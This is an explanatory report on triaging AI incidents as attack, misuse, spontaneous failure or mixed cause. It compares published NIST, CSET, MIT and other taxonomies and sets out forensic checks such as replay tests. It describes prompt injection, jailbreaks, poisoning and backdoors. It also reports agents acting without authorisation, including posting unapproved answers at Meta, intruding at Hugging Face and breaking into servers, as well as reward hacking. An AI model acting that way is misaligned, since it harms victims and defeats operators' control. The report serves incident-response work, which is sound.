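# Triage of AI Incidents: Attack, Misuse, Spontaneous Failure or Mixed Cause

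## What responders are trying to tell apart

When an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, responders first sort the incident by likely cause and urgency. This sorting, called triage, determines who handles the incident and how. Responders usually have minutes or hours and seldom know the cause yet, so they work from a first classification, which is the cause they assign before the investigation is complete. Security teams have long sorted computer incidents in much the same way, but AI incidents are harder to sort because the same harmful output can come from a person who wanted it or from a defect nobody knew about.

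Suppose a company's customer service AI, which can read customers' records, emails one customer's file to a stranger. The log shows the file, the stranger's address and the time, and at least six explanations fit those details.

The stranger may have chatted with the assistant and talked it into releasing a record that its developers had trained it to withhold. This is called a jailbreak, which is input by which a user gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Or the stranger may never have used the assistant, and instead sent the company an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant followed when it read the inbox. This is called a prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that prompt injection works because a language model does not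 receive data and instructions through separate channels. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, through which an outsider could extract data from a user's session without the user clicking on anything.

Someone may instead have tampered with the assistant's training data or the sources it consults, which is called data poisoning. If the contact list now shows the stranger's address next to the customer's name, the assistant followed the list correctly and still sent the file to the stranger. A dishonest employee who is authorized to use the assistant can simply tell it to send the file, without tampering with anything.

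In the two remaining explanations, nobody meant to harm the customer. The assistant may have sent the file because doing so closed a support ticket it had been assigned. Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, and that arises from training or from the pursuit of a task, is called emergent misbehaviour. Alternatively, the model may have done everything right, and the software around it delivered the result to the wrong person.

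A routing fault of that last kind hit ChatGPT in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the servers shared a pool of connections to a store of user information, and a bug in an open-source library could corrupt a connection if a request was cancelled at the wrong moment. The next, unrelated request on that connection could then receive data left over from someone else's. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover data happened to be of the expected type, it was returned as a valid answer. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations. Over the next nine hours, some subscription confirmation emails containing another customer's card type and last four card digits went to the wrong people. A recipient could not have told from the email whether a bug or an attacker had caused the leak.

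### Attack, misuse, spontaneous failure

An adversary is a person or group that deliberately brings about the harmful behaviour. A model acting on its own is not an adversary, however purposeful its behaviour looks. In an attack, an adversary deliberately compromises an AI system, its data or its instructions, as with the injected email and the poisoned contact list. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI system to do harm, as when the employee has the file sent. Spontaneous failure is harmful behaviour that no adversary sought, whether caused by training, design, configuration or an ordinary software fault. An incident has a mixed cause when two or more of these contributed to it.

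A spontaneous failure can involve human action. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, citing a report in The Information, describes a March 2026 incident that began when an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Someone acted on the answer, which was flawed, and for over two hours engineers could see company data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Although a person took the decisive step, this was a spontaneous failure because nobody in ITPro's account was trying to expose anything.

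A jailbreak is a technique that can serve either an attack or misuse, so it does not identify the cause of an incident. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a form of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's own user, and list three goals for such prompting: enabling misuse, invading privacy, and violating integrity, for instance by manipulating the tools that an agent can call. A stranger who uses a jailbreak to get a customer's file from a company's assistant is attacking the company. If he uses the same wording to get a convincing script for defrauding pensioners, that is misuse, because the company's records and instructions stay as they were and the victims are elsewhere. A responder who enters "jailbreak" as the cause has recorded how the incident happened, but still has to find out what the jailbreak was for and who needs protecting.

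The narrower use of "attack" is best justified by what the owner has to do afterwards. After the fraud script, the owner has to deal with a user and strengthen the model's refusal of such requests, but has no intruder to remove or data to restore. Whether a jailbroken model counts as a "working" system is a weaker basis for the distinction, since its safeguards have just failed. Vassilev and colleagues lean towards that objection and count the enabling of misuse among attacks, whereas Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, propose grouping misuse with malfunction and keeping attacks on AI separate.

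Poisoning is an attack only because its definition includes intent. If a clerk mistypes an address in the contact list, the assistant will behave just as it would if a thief had entered the same wrong address. The difference is in how the entry got there, and the source can be far from the incident. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers often assemble training sets from lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Such an attacker never enters the company's systems.

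The remaining category is design flaws, which are weaknesses in how engineers built or configured a system. A design flaw may cause a failure by itself, or an adversary may exploit it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to computer incidents, includes both cases in its definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that someone may intentionally exploit or that an event may accidentally trigger.

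Microsoft 365 Copilot had both a spontaneous failure and a vulnerability to attack within months. In February 2026 it was picking up emails that their owners had labelled confidential. Microsoft attributed this to "a code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, in an incident report quoted by TechInformed. SearchLeak, a vulnerability that the security firm Varonis discovered and Microsoft patched, followed in June. Attackers could use it to steal emails and authentication codes through crafted links, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor. In both cases the product handled mail in ways that its users had not allowed, but only the June flaw needed an attacker to do harm.

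Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* similarly pairs two exposures from February and March 2026. Customer chats and voice recordings from Sears Home Services were publicly accessible, and an AI agent compromised an internal knowledge system at a large consulting firm. Wharton traces both to rushed or misconfigured deployments.

Nearly every attack exploits some weakness, so if an exploited flaw were enough to make a cause "mixed", the label would cover almost every attack. The label is more informative when the failure added harmful behaviour of its own. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction to send a file, and an unrelated bug might also send it to forty other people.

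### Three questions that people run together

Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) attributes harm from prompt injection to the AI system's "malfunction and misuse". Software wrote that text, so it is poor evidence of anyone's considered view, but the confusion is common. The phrase merges three separate questions: whether anyone intended the harm, whether anyone compromised the system by gaining control or access without authority, and whether the system did what its makers built it to do.

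The answers come apart as soon as one puts the questions to the assistant and the misdirected file.

| What happened | Intended harm? | Compromised system? | Worked as built? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger jailbreaks the assistant to get the file | Yes | Yes, its records | No | Attack |
| Stranger hides instructions in an email | Yes | Yes, its instructions | No | Attack |
| Stranger alters the contact list | Yes | Yes, its data | Yes | Attack |
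| Employee orders the file sent | Yes | No | Yes | Misuse |
| Assistant sends the file to close a ticket | No | No | No | Spontaneous failure |
| Software delivers the file to the wrong person | No | No | No | Spontaneous failure |
| Assistant copies the file to everyone on a ticket, as specified | No | No | Yes | Spontaneous failure (design flaw) |

An engineer who tests the assistant after the contact list has changed will find it working as designed, and may conclude that there was no attack. The assistant will also pass this test in the case of the dishonest employee, and in the last row, where the specification was foolish but nobody meant any harm. The first two attacks, however, succeed by making the assistant misbehave. Responders therefore learn almost nothing about whether an adversary was involved from whether the assistant malfunctioned or worked as designed.

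Responders can use these questions to decide whether to look for an opponent, but not to locate the defect. The ticket-closing assistant and the routing fault get identical answers, although fixing the first means changing the model's training or instructions and fixing the second means changing the delivery software.

The table omits one combination, a compromised system where no person intended the harm. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was such a case. Hugging Face reported it as a crime, and OpenAI then traced it to its own models under test. The combination used to seem nearly impossible because a break-in was assumed to need a person, and this incident is the main reason for keeping the first two questions separate.

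The third question is also harder to answer for a model than for ordinary software. Guidance from Microsoft's security staff notes that with a conventional bug, responders trace a known code path, find the defect and patch it, and the same input reliably reproduces the failure. A model's bad output may come from the interaction of training data, later fine-tuning, the user's context and any documents the system retrieved. Investigators may narrow down those factors without isolating a single defect. What the makers "built it to do" depends on their aims in training and their written instructions, neither of which settles every case.

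### Where triage falls in the response cycle

Nelson and colleagues' guide, Special Publication 800-61 revision 3, replaced a 2012 version that described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. Incidents were rarer then, and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Now recovery often takes weeks or months, and the guide divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting policy, understanding risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Teams use lessons from all six functions to improve continuously, without waiting for the incident to end.

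Triage comes at the start of Respond. In the misdirected file example, monitoring picks up an odd outgoing email under Detect, and an analyst compares the event with the organisation's criteria and declares an incident. The guide has analysts apply those criteria to "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so assumptions enter before the response begins. Under Respond, the team first makes a preliminary review to check that the event is really an incident and to judge how severe and urgent it is. In a more detailed review, the team then assigns a type and a priority and chooses a strategy. Sorting by cause as well as urgency takes place across both reviews.

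Nelson and colleagues give data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service as example incident types. "Data breach" names an effect, so it fits all six explanations of the misdirected file equally well. The other three name things that attackers do. Cause comes in mainly through the characterisation of the threat actor, which the guide lists among the factors a team might weigh when setting priorities. The guide covers the search for the root cause separately, under incident analysis. These entries describe outcomes and do not form a strict timetable, and teams will pursue several at once. But a team has to choose a strategy for an active incident before that analysis is finished, and perhaps before it has begun. The guide recommends balancing quick recovery against the wish to observe the attacker, which requires some view on whether there is an attacker.

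### An opponent who adapts and hides

The guide's definition of an incident is broad enough to include faults. It covers any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority, and any violation of security policy. Nelson and colleagues also warn that anomalies can have benign origins. But all seven of their example incidents begin with an attacker.

Much of their advice follows from that picture. An intruder wants to stay, so responders should look for persistence, meaning ways back in that survive the first clean-up, and should check machines that nobody has yet reported as affected. If they search superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed. After a very capable intrusion, they may have to replace the hardware. Some organisations steer an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment, to watch him and gather evidence. The guide calls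 the delay dangerous because he may use the time to extend his access. Microsoft's advice on AI incidents makes the same assumption when it treats lists of blocked inputs as a stopgap because "adversaries adapt."

All these measures make sense against someone who reacts to them. The fault in the ChatGPT servers could not react. It did not move to another library when OpenAI patched the first, and OpenAI could search the logs for affected users without wondering whether someone had edited them. OpenAI could also publish the whole mechanism that same week, since there was no opponent to forewarn. A fault can still be hard to see. OpenAI first knew of chat titles appearing in the wrong accounts and discovered the exposed payment details only on deeper investigation. But nobody was moving or concealing the fault, so a thorough enough search would find it.

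AI systems weaken this contrast in two ways. First, as Microsoft points out, a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. A failure can therefore disappear when responders try to reproduce it, and they may mistake this for concealment or a successful repair. Second, the NIST taxonomy defines an agent as software that takes self-directed actions in service of a larger goal that someone has set for it. If responders block one route to the goal, the agent may try another, even with no adversary involved. A routing fault never does this, so a problem that shifts in response to containment is good evidence that something is pursuing a goal. It is weaker evidence that a person is responsible, because emergent misbehaviour can shift in the same way.

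## How published schemes sort AI incidents

Responders usually pick a first classification from an existing list. Government agencies, researchers and incident database maintainers have published several for AI. The categories overlap, but the lists' creators started from different questions, so the same incident can fall under different headings. The lists differ most on misuse.

### Was the AI system the target?

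In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon divided incidents by the AI system's role. Their category "AI under attack" covers cases where the AI is the object of the incident because an adversary compromises its security. It includes prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and compromise of the suppliers or computers that a model depends on.

The other category, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system whose security nobody has compromised. The AI is then the subject of the incident. Examples include a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measure its trainers set without doing what they wanted.

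NIST planned one workstream to update cybersecurity incident response for attacks on AI and another to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. NIST's published workshop agenda had separate sessions and breakout groups for the two. This division is convenient for NIST because its general incident guide already covers intruders at length, and it can extend that guide to poisoned training data more easily than to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

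The wording has changed since May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November notice announcing the workshop report, describes the second group as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a revised guide with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The notice still listed the revision as future work.

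In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows a prompt injection, or acts on a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model, its actions count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

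The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. An agent that breaks into someone's servers without being asked to causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, or moves machinery it was supposed to leave alone, may cause only a control incident.

This definition is useful because "malfunction" is an odd word for an agent that has skilfully done something forbidden, but the definition is hard to apply during triage. Responders who find an agent on a third party's server can quickly see that nobody authorised it to be there. To call the action uninstructed, they also have to rule out that anything the agent read beforehand contained a hidden instruction.

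### Did anyone mean harm?

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts harms first by intent. It distinguishes six ways in which AI leads to harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

On the intentional side, "harm by design" covers systems that developers build to do harm, such as apps for making fake nude images of real people. "AI misuse" covers cases where the user intends harm but the developer did not. "Attacks on AI systems" covers harm from cyberattacks on those systems, and Hoffmann includes jailbreaks in this category.

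Among the unintentional categories, "AI failures" are errors, malfunctions and biased outputs. "Failures of human oversight" occur when people who should have caught a problem let it through. Hoffmann's example is a voice-recognition system used to detect cheating in an English test for migrants to Britain. It flagged 97% of the recordings, yet reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their findings. "Integration harm" occurs when a working system is used in the wrong setting. Chicago's gunfire detectors led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number.

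Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press reports, and then applied them to a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of those. An incident could involve several mechanisms, so the counts for all six add up to more than 200. In 48 cases the harm looked deliberate, but the available information did not show whether a developer had built the model for harm or a user had misused an ordinary one. Outsiders can seldom tell which model was involved.

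Hoffmann points out that many incidents lie between accident and malice, because developers neglected to consider the consequences or recklessly ignored them. Where the motives of developers or deployers are unclear, the study assumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is reasonable for a researcher sorting closed cases from news reports, but responders who applied it to a suspected break-in would be assuming an accident before anyone had looked for an intruder.

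*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) sorts incidents into intentional and unintentional. The division comes from 2021 work by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor serving US national security agencies, and the law firm BNH.AI. Brennen explains "unintentional" as not involving an attacker, so in practice the choice is between attack and failure. Her intentional examples are all things people do to a model, such as poisoning its data, planting a backdoor or copying it. The unintentional ones include discrimination, user error and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives). A responder can make this choice quickly, but none of the examples involves a person using a properly working model to hurt someone else.

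The causal taxonomy in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository treats intent as one of three separate fields. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists the fields as the entity responsible (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). The repository is a catalogue of risks that people have since used to label incidents. Because the fields are separate, a classifier can record who or what acted without first choosing a single label for the whole incident.

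### Where misuse belongs

Suppose a man uses a public chatbot to run a fraud campaign against pensioners. Raunak and Cihon would group this with malfunctions because nobody has compromised the chatbot, while Hoffmann would group it with attacks because the man meant harm. They agree about what happened but classify it differently because their categories serve different purposes.

Sorting incidents by whether the AI system was compromised helps its owner plan technical work, since the fraud, unlike an attack, leaves no damaged system to restore. The owner may also be able to tell from its own records whether this happened, without working out anyone's motives.

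The drawback is that "misuse or malfunction" groups together incidents that need very different handling. Raunak and Cihon's examples include a state actor running offensive cyber operations through multiple accounts and a chatbot whose flattery encourages a user's delusions. The state actor can continue through other accounts if the provider closes one, while the chatbot case involves no adversary. A team that receives both will still have to separate them by intent before it can do much about either.

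Sorting by intent is better for deciding whom to pursue. Someone who wanted the harm may try again, so responders have reason to look for that person's other accounts and keep evidence for the police. Hoffmann similarly argues that the right preventive measures depend on which actor means harm, which is the developer in harm by design and the user in misuse. She adds that security practices may help against both misuse and attack but do nothing about integration harm. On that view, grouping misuse with hallucination makes it harder to see that misuse and attack share remedies.

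A system owner can't tell from the label "intentional" whether its systems are safe, because the label covers both a pension fraud and an email that hijacks a company's assistant. Intent is also hard to establish early, when responders may have only an account name.

Responders have little reason to choose between the two questions during triage. If a form has a field for each, they can record the fraud as deliberate harm with no system compromise and send it to people who investigate abuse.

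### Four incidents under five schemes

The table applies each scheme's published wording to the same four cases, which makes the differences easier to see. In the prompt injection case, an outsider's email gets a company's assistant to send out a customer's file. In the fraud case, a man uses a public chatbot to write to the pensioners he is targeting, and the chatbot does as he asks. In the medical case, a chatbot invents a dose and a patient takes it. In the fourth case, an agent working on a permitted task breaks into another company's servers, though nobody told it to.

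| Scheme | Prompt injection | Fraud with a chatbot | Hallucinated dose | Unasked break-in by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raunak and Cihon | AI under attack | Misuse or malfunction | Misuse or malfunction | Misuse or malfunction; perhaps also AI under attack if the victim runs AI systems |
| Hoffmann | Attack on an AI system | AI misuse, or harm by design if the chatbot was built for fraud | AI failure, plus failure of human oversight if a clinician approved the dose | AI failure, loosely |
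| Brennen | Intentional | Intentional by the label, but unlike any listed example | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| MIT fields, from Mylius | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI; intent unclear; timing depends on whether the agent was still under test |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Not a control incident | Not a control incident | Not a control incident | Control incident, and a cybersecurity incident for the victim |

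The prompt injection causes the least trouble, but its MIT entries are identical to those for the fraud. The three fields do not record whether anyone compromised the AI system, so a company could not find break-ins in its records by searching these fields alone.

The break-in that nobody asked for fits these schemes worst. Under the MIT fields, one classifier might enter "intentional" because the agent pursued the break-in as a step towards its goal, and another might enter "unintentional" because no person wanted it. The closest of Hoffmann's mechanisms is "AI failure", since the developer did not expect the behaviour, but an agent that gets through a stranger's defences has not made an error in the usual sense. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists three roles an AI system may play in an incident: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. The deceiver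 and the force-multiplier each work for an attacker or a defender, but the intruding agent works for neither.

The victim and the agent's owner may also classify the same break-in differently and both be right, because the victim sees an ordinary intrusion while the owner sees a failure to control its own agent. Of the five schemes, only the October guidance explicitly provides for both descriptions.

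Small changes to the facts would put more incidents in two categories. If the fraudster first had to jailbreak the chatbot, his adversarial prompts would be on Raunak and Cihon's list of attacks and his crime would be on their list of misuse. Hoffmann expects such cases and notes that attackers often target AI systems in order to misuse them. Copying a model can also fall under either category. Raunak and Cihon class model theft as an attack, but they class distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs) as misuse when a threat actor does it to obtain a version without safeguards.

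Definitions based on security properties can also cover accidents. Raunak and Cihon describe "AI under attack" as adversarial, but their working definition, shared with a CISA playbook, covers any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system "without lawful authority". On its own, this definition would include the 2023 ChatGPT routing fault, which had no adversary.

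Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) run into a similar difficulty in *Position*. Their proposed taxonomy for AI security incidents requires an actual or potential effect on one of the same three properties, together with harm of a listed kind, such as injury to health. Following an international standard, they define integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Read literally, the taxonomy therefore includes a hallucinated dose that injures a patient, although the examples they discuss are attacks. It excludes the fraud because they leave out offensive uses of AI.

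Even the names of techniques vary. Hoffmann uses "prompt injection" when users themselves write prompts to get round a model's safeguards, but other writers call this jailbreaking. An analyst who counted prompt injections across two organisations could therefore be combining different techniques. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the May workshop discussed the need for consistent terminology.

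### Whether classifiers agree

Overlapping categories would matter less if people still sorted incidents the same way. The available evidence is thin and only indirectly relevant, because it compares a model's severity ratings with a human's. Mylius built a tool that uses a large language model to read the reports on each case in the AI Incident Database, assign the MIT categories and then rate the severity of each kind of harm. Spot-checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings were much further apart, which Mylius attributed in some cases to sparse or inconsistent reports.

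These checks concerned severity, so they do not show how often the tool's classifications would match a human's on intent or on who was responsible. Mylius describes them as preliminary and advises readers to treat the patterns in the data as illustrative. The tool's task was also easier than a responder's, because it used published accounts written after the event.

Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassification, so the severity step receives only structured information about the harms. A person triaging a ticket headed "we've been hacked" may be influenced in a similar way. Filling in structured fields for what happened before anyone names a cause would be a simple precaution, though Mylius did not test it on people.

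Bieringer and colleagues used human classifiers to improve the taxonomy itself. Three of them applied a draft to incidents from existing databases and corrected the flaws that came up. Any organisation could do the same with its own triage form and a few dozen old incidents. If two people classified each incident separately, the organisation would also learn which categories they confuse.

Such a trial would also show how many incidents fit no category. Microsoft warns that where an organisation has no suitable categories, its triage process will default to "other" and "lose signal". The warning concerns kinds of harm, because conventional security categories have no obvious place for a model that produces dangerous instructions or content aimed at a particular group. It applies equally to causes. If the only options are attack and failure, one analyst may file a break-in that nobody asked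 the AI to attempt under "other", while a colleague may force it into "attack", and a later search for such cases will miss some. The category "misuse or malfunction" can also lose signal, because it covers every harm that does not involve a compromise. An organisation that adopts it will need subcategories to separate a wrong dose from an agent that gets into a stranger's server.

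## Evidence that separates attack, misuse and spontaneous failure

A list of causes helps responders only if they can find evidence for choosing one. In the example of the misdirected file, the log fitted six explanations, and a closer reading will rule out few of them. Responders have to collect evidence that is missing from the log, compare the failure with similar ones, and rerun the assistant under changed conditions.

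Responders can distinguish attack, misuse and spontaneous failure largely through six early checks. It makes sense to start with the evidence that disappears soonest and to make easy comparisons before running experiments. The sixth check, a search for traces outside the model, usually falls to network security staff, who can begin it at once. No single check establishes the cause, so responders have to combine the results, in effect treating them as probabilities.

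### Preserving the context and the tool calls

A model's context is all the material it has to work from when it produces an answer, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, retrieved documents, and the results of earlier tool calls (the model's requests to other software, such as a mail program). In the case of the misdirected file, responders can search the full context for an email containing hidden instructions or a message from an employee ordering the file sent. If they find neither, altered data and emergent misbehaviour become more likely. If the tool call names the right customer and the file still went to the stranger, the fault is in the delivery software.

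*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of information that investigators need about an incident involving an agent. The first is activity logs covering the inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it, such as filters, with times and identifiers. The second is documentation of the system, including the exact version, its history of changes, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The third is information about the agent's tools, covering what each one allowed the agent to do, how the agent obtained access, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the incident. Tool calls alone may not show how the agent obtained access, because an agent using a password its owner gave it may make the same calls as one that found the password in a file.

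Much of this evidence disappears quickly. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank it from shortest-lived to longest-lived. The model's momentary internal state is the shortest-lived, because the next request may overwrite it in the chip's memory. The assembled context usually disappears when the request ends, unless someone arranged beforehand to log it. Logs and document stores last longer, and the trained model and its training data last longest. They advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would explain more.

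*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic study of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session with the messages, the tool calls and their results. It also writes separate runtime logs, but deletes log files more than 24 hours old when the application starts. Restarting the agent to fix an apparent bug may therefore destroy some of these logs. The study points out that the two records are most useful together, because a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript.

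A complete transcript can still mislead. When an OpenClaw agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as coming from the "user", and a responder could mistake them for a person's orders. Some providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so part of the reasoning may be missing. Ezell and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. If the reasoning mentions an instruction in an email, that is a good lead for a prompt injection, but responders can't rule out the email just because the reasoning omits it.

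### Whether the failures cluster

Responders next look for similar failures and check what they have in common. If they all come from one account, misuse or a jailbreak by that user is likely. If they all start after the system reads the same mailbox or web page, the likely cause is a prompt injection or a poisoned source. Failures confined to one model version suggest a cause in its training, which may have produced emergent misbehaviour or included poisoned data. Failures confined to certain servers or hours are more likely to be ordinary faults.

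The account is the least reliable of these clues. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A responder who grouped that activity by account would have traced it to the company whose key was stolen. The input source can also mislead, because an oddly formatted document may trigger the same bug every time the system reads it, even though nobody planted anything in it.

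The effects of an ordinary fault can even cluster by user. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025, with no adversary involved. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users had repeated trouble while others had none. A responder who looked only at complaints might have suspected that someone was targeting the affected users.

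The second fault came from a misconfiguration, on 25 August, of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting. At about the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word, which led to the third fault. The code exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and the bug sometimes excluded the most probable word.

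Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services did not get the second and third faults, which is hard to explain if the problem was in the model itself. This comparison was evidence against poisoned training data or a hidden backdoor, either of which a stray Thai greeting might suggest. Responders could make the comparison only after separating the three sets of symptoms. Together, the reports looked like random degradation, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

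Clustering works best after responders have sorted the failures by what went wrong. If forty complaints come from three faults, the accounts, versions and times will not match any one fault well. The scope can also change late in an investigation. On 12 September, Anthropic extended the second issue to another model, Opus 3, in *Model output quality* (2025), its public status log for the incident. Ten minutes later, it announced there that it had identified the root causes.

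### Whether it began after a change

The third check compares the start of the failure with recent changes to the system. If the failure began an hour after an update and users' behaviour had not changed, a spontaneous failure is more likely. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a change log for each model version that covers its training data, the human feedback and learning methods used in training, and the surrounding software. Without one, responders have to rely on colleagues to remember what they deployed, and routine changes are easy to forget.

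For example, on 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced work between servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. At the worst hour, on 31 August, this routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change looked ordinary. The change had only worsened a fault that was already more than three weeks old, so a search limited to the day of the jump would have missed the original error.

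An update may also expose a weakness that someone else introduced long before. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem with dropped words. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem, but this exposed the compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. In a case like this, reversing the latest change stops the harm but doesn't locate the defect.

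Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent to changes made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning, the second contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and the third told the model to be brief. Each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect again looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Engineers tested the third change using the same method as a replay test, removing lines from Anthropic's system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%.

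Adversaries can also cause a sudden onset, for example when someone publishes a working jailbreak or a supplier passes on an update that an intruder has altered. A large service also changes so often that almost any incident will come shortly after some change. The timing is therefore much better evidence when the failure affects only the users or servers that received the update.

### Replaying the incident without the suspect input

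In a replay test, responders rerun the recorded input with one element changed to see whether the failure recurs. If the assistant sends the customer's file with the suspicious email in its context but not without it, the email probably caused the failure. If it sends the file either way, responders should look at the user's request, the model's training and the surrounding software.

Agents complicate this because each step depends on the last. If responders restart the whole task, the agent may take a different route and never open the email with the injected text. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying the recorded tool calls up to the first step at which that text is in the agent's context, and checking that the rebuilt prompt matches the original byte for byte. The agent then runs freely from that step to the end of the task several times, and the experimenters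 record whether it obeys the injection each time. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet could use it too. However, the experiment used a simulated environment that can be reset exactly, and a real mailbox will have changed since the incident. Responders need a saved copy of the mailbox, and the replay must not be able to send real emails.

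The two runs should differ only in the suspect text, and this should be checked, because any other difference could also explain a change in the agent's behaviour. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) inserted injections into recordings of clean runs on four models and compared the results with real attacked runs. The two prompts matched exactly in 85–89% of pairs, and in the rest something besides the injection differed. The paper also uses harmless look-alikes to measure false alarms by injection detectors. One keeps the layout and signature of a malicious message but only reports that a meeting has moved. A responder could replace the suspect email with a similar look-alike to test whether the agent reacts to the instruction or only to the unusual format.

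Deleting the email can also remove facts that the agent needs. If the stranger's address appears only in that email, the assistant cannot send him the file once the email is gone, whatever made it do so originally. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, deals with this by weakening outside content's power to direct the agent while keeping the facts that the task requires. It then checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call, allowing for small differences. If the call disappears, the content was probably steering the agent.

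*AgentSentry* (2026), another such defence, varies the user's request as well. It replays the step with either the original request or a fixed substitute, and with the outside content either intact or cleaned of suspicious instructions. It can run each of these four combinations several times. A responder could use the same design after an incident and read the results roughly as follows.

| When the harmful call recurs | Where to look first |
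|---|---|
| Whenever the outside content is intact, whatever the request | Prompt injection or a poisoned document |
| Whenever the user's request is intact, even with cleaned content | The user's own instructions, or the model's handling of an ordinary request |
| Only when both are intact | An interaction, such as a vague request and a misleading document |
| In all four combinations | The system prompt, the model's training or the surrounding software |

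None of these results establishes intent, since a supplier's badly worded email could steer the assistant as effectively as a thief's. The second row covers both a dishonest employee and an assistant that releases a file to close a ticket, so responders have to read the request to tell which occurred.

### Replaying it on an earlier model version

The fifth check runs the recorded input on an earlier version of the model. If the earlier version handles it safely and the current one fails, something in the update probably contributed. That makes emergent misbehaviour or poisoned training data more likely. If both versions fail, the cause is more likely to be the input, the surrounding software or a weakness that both versions share.

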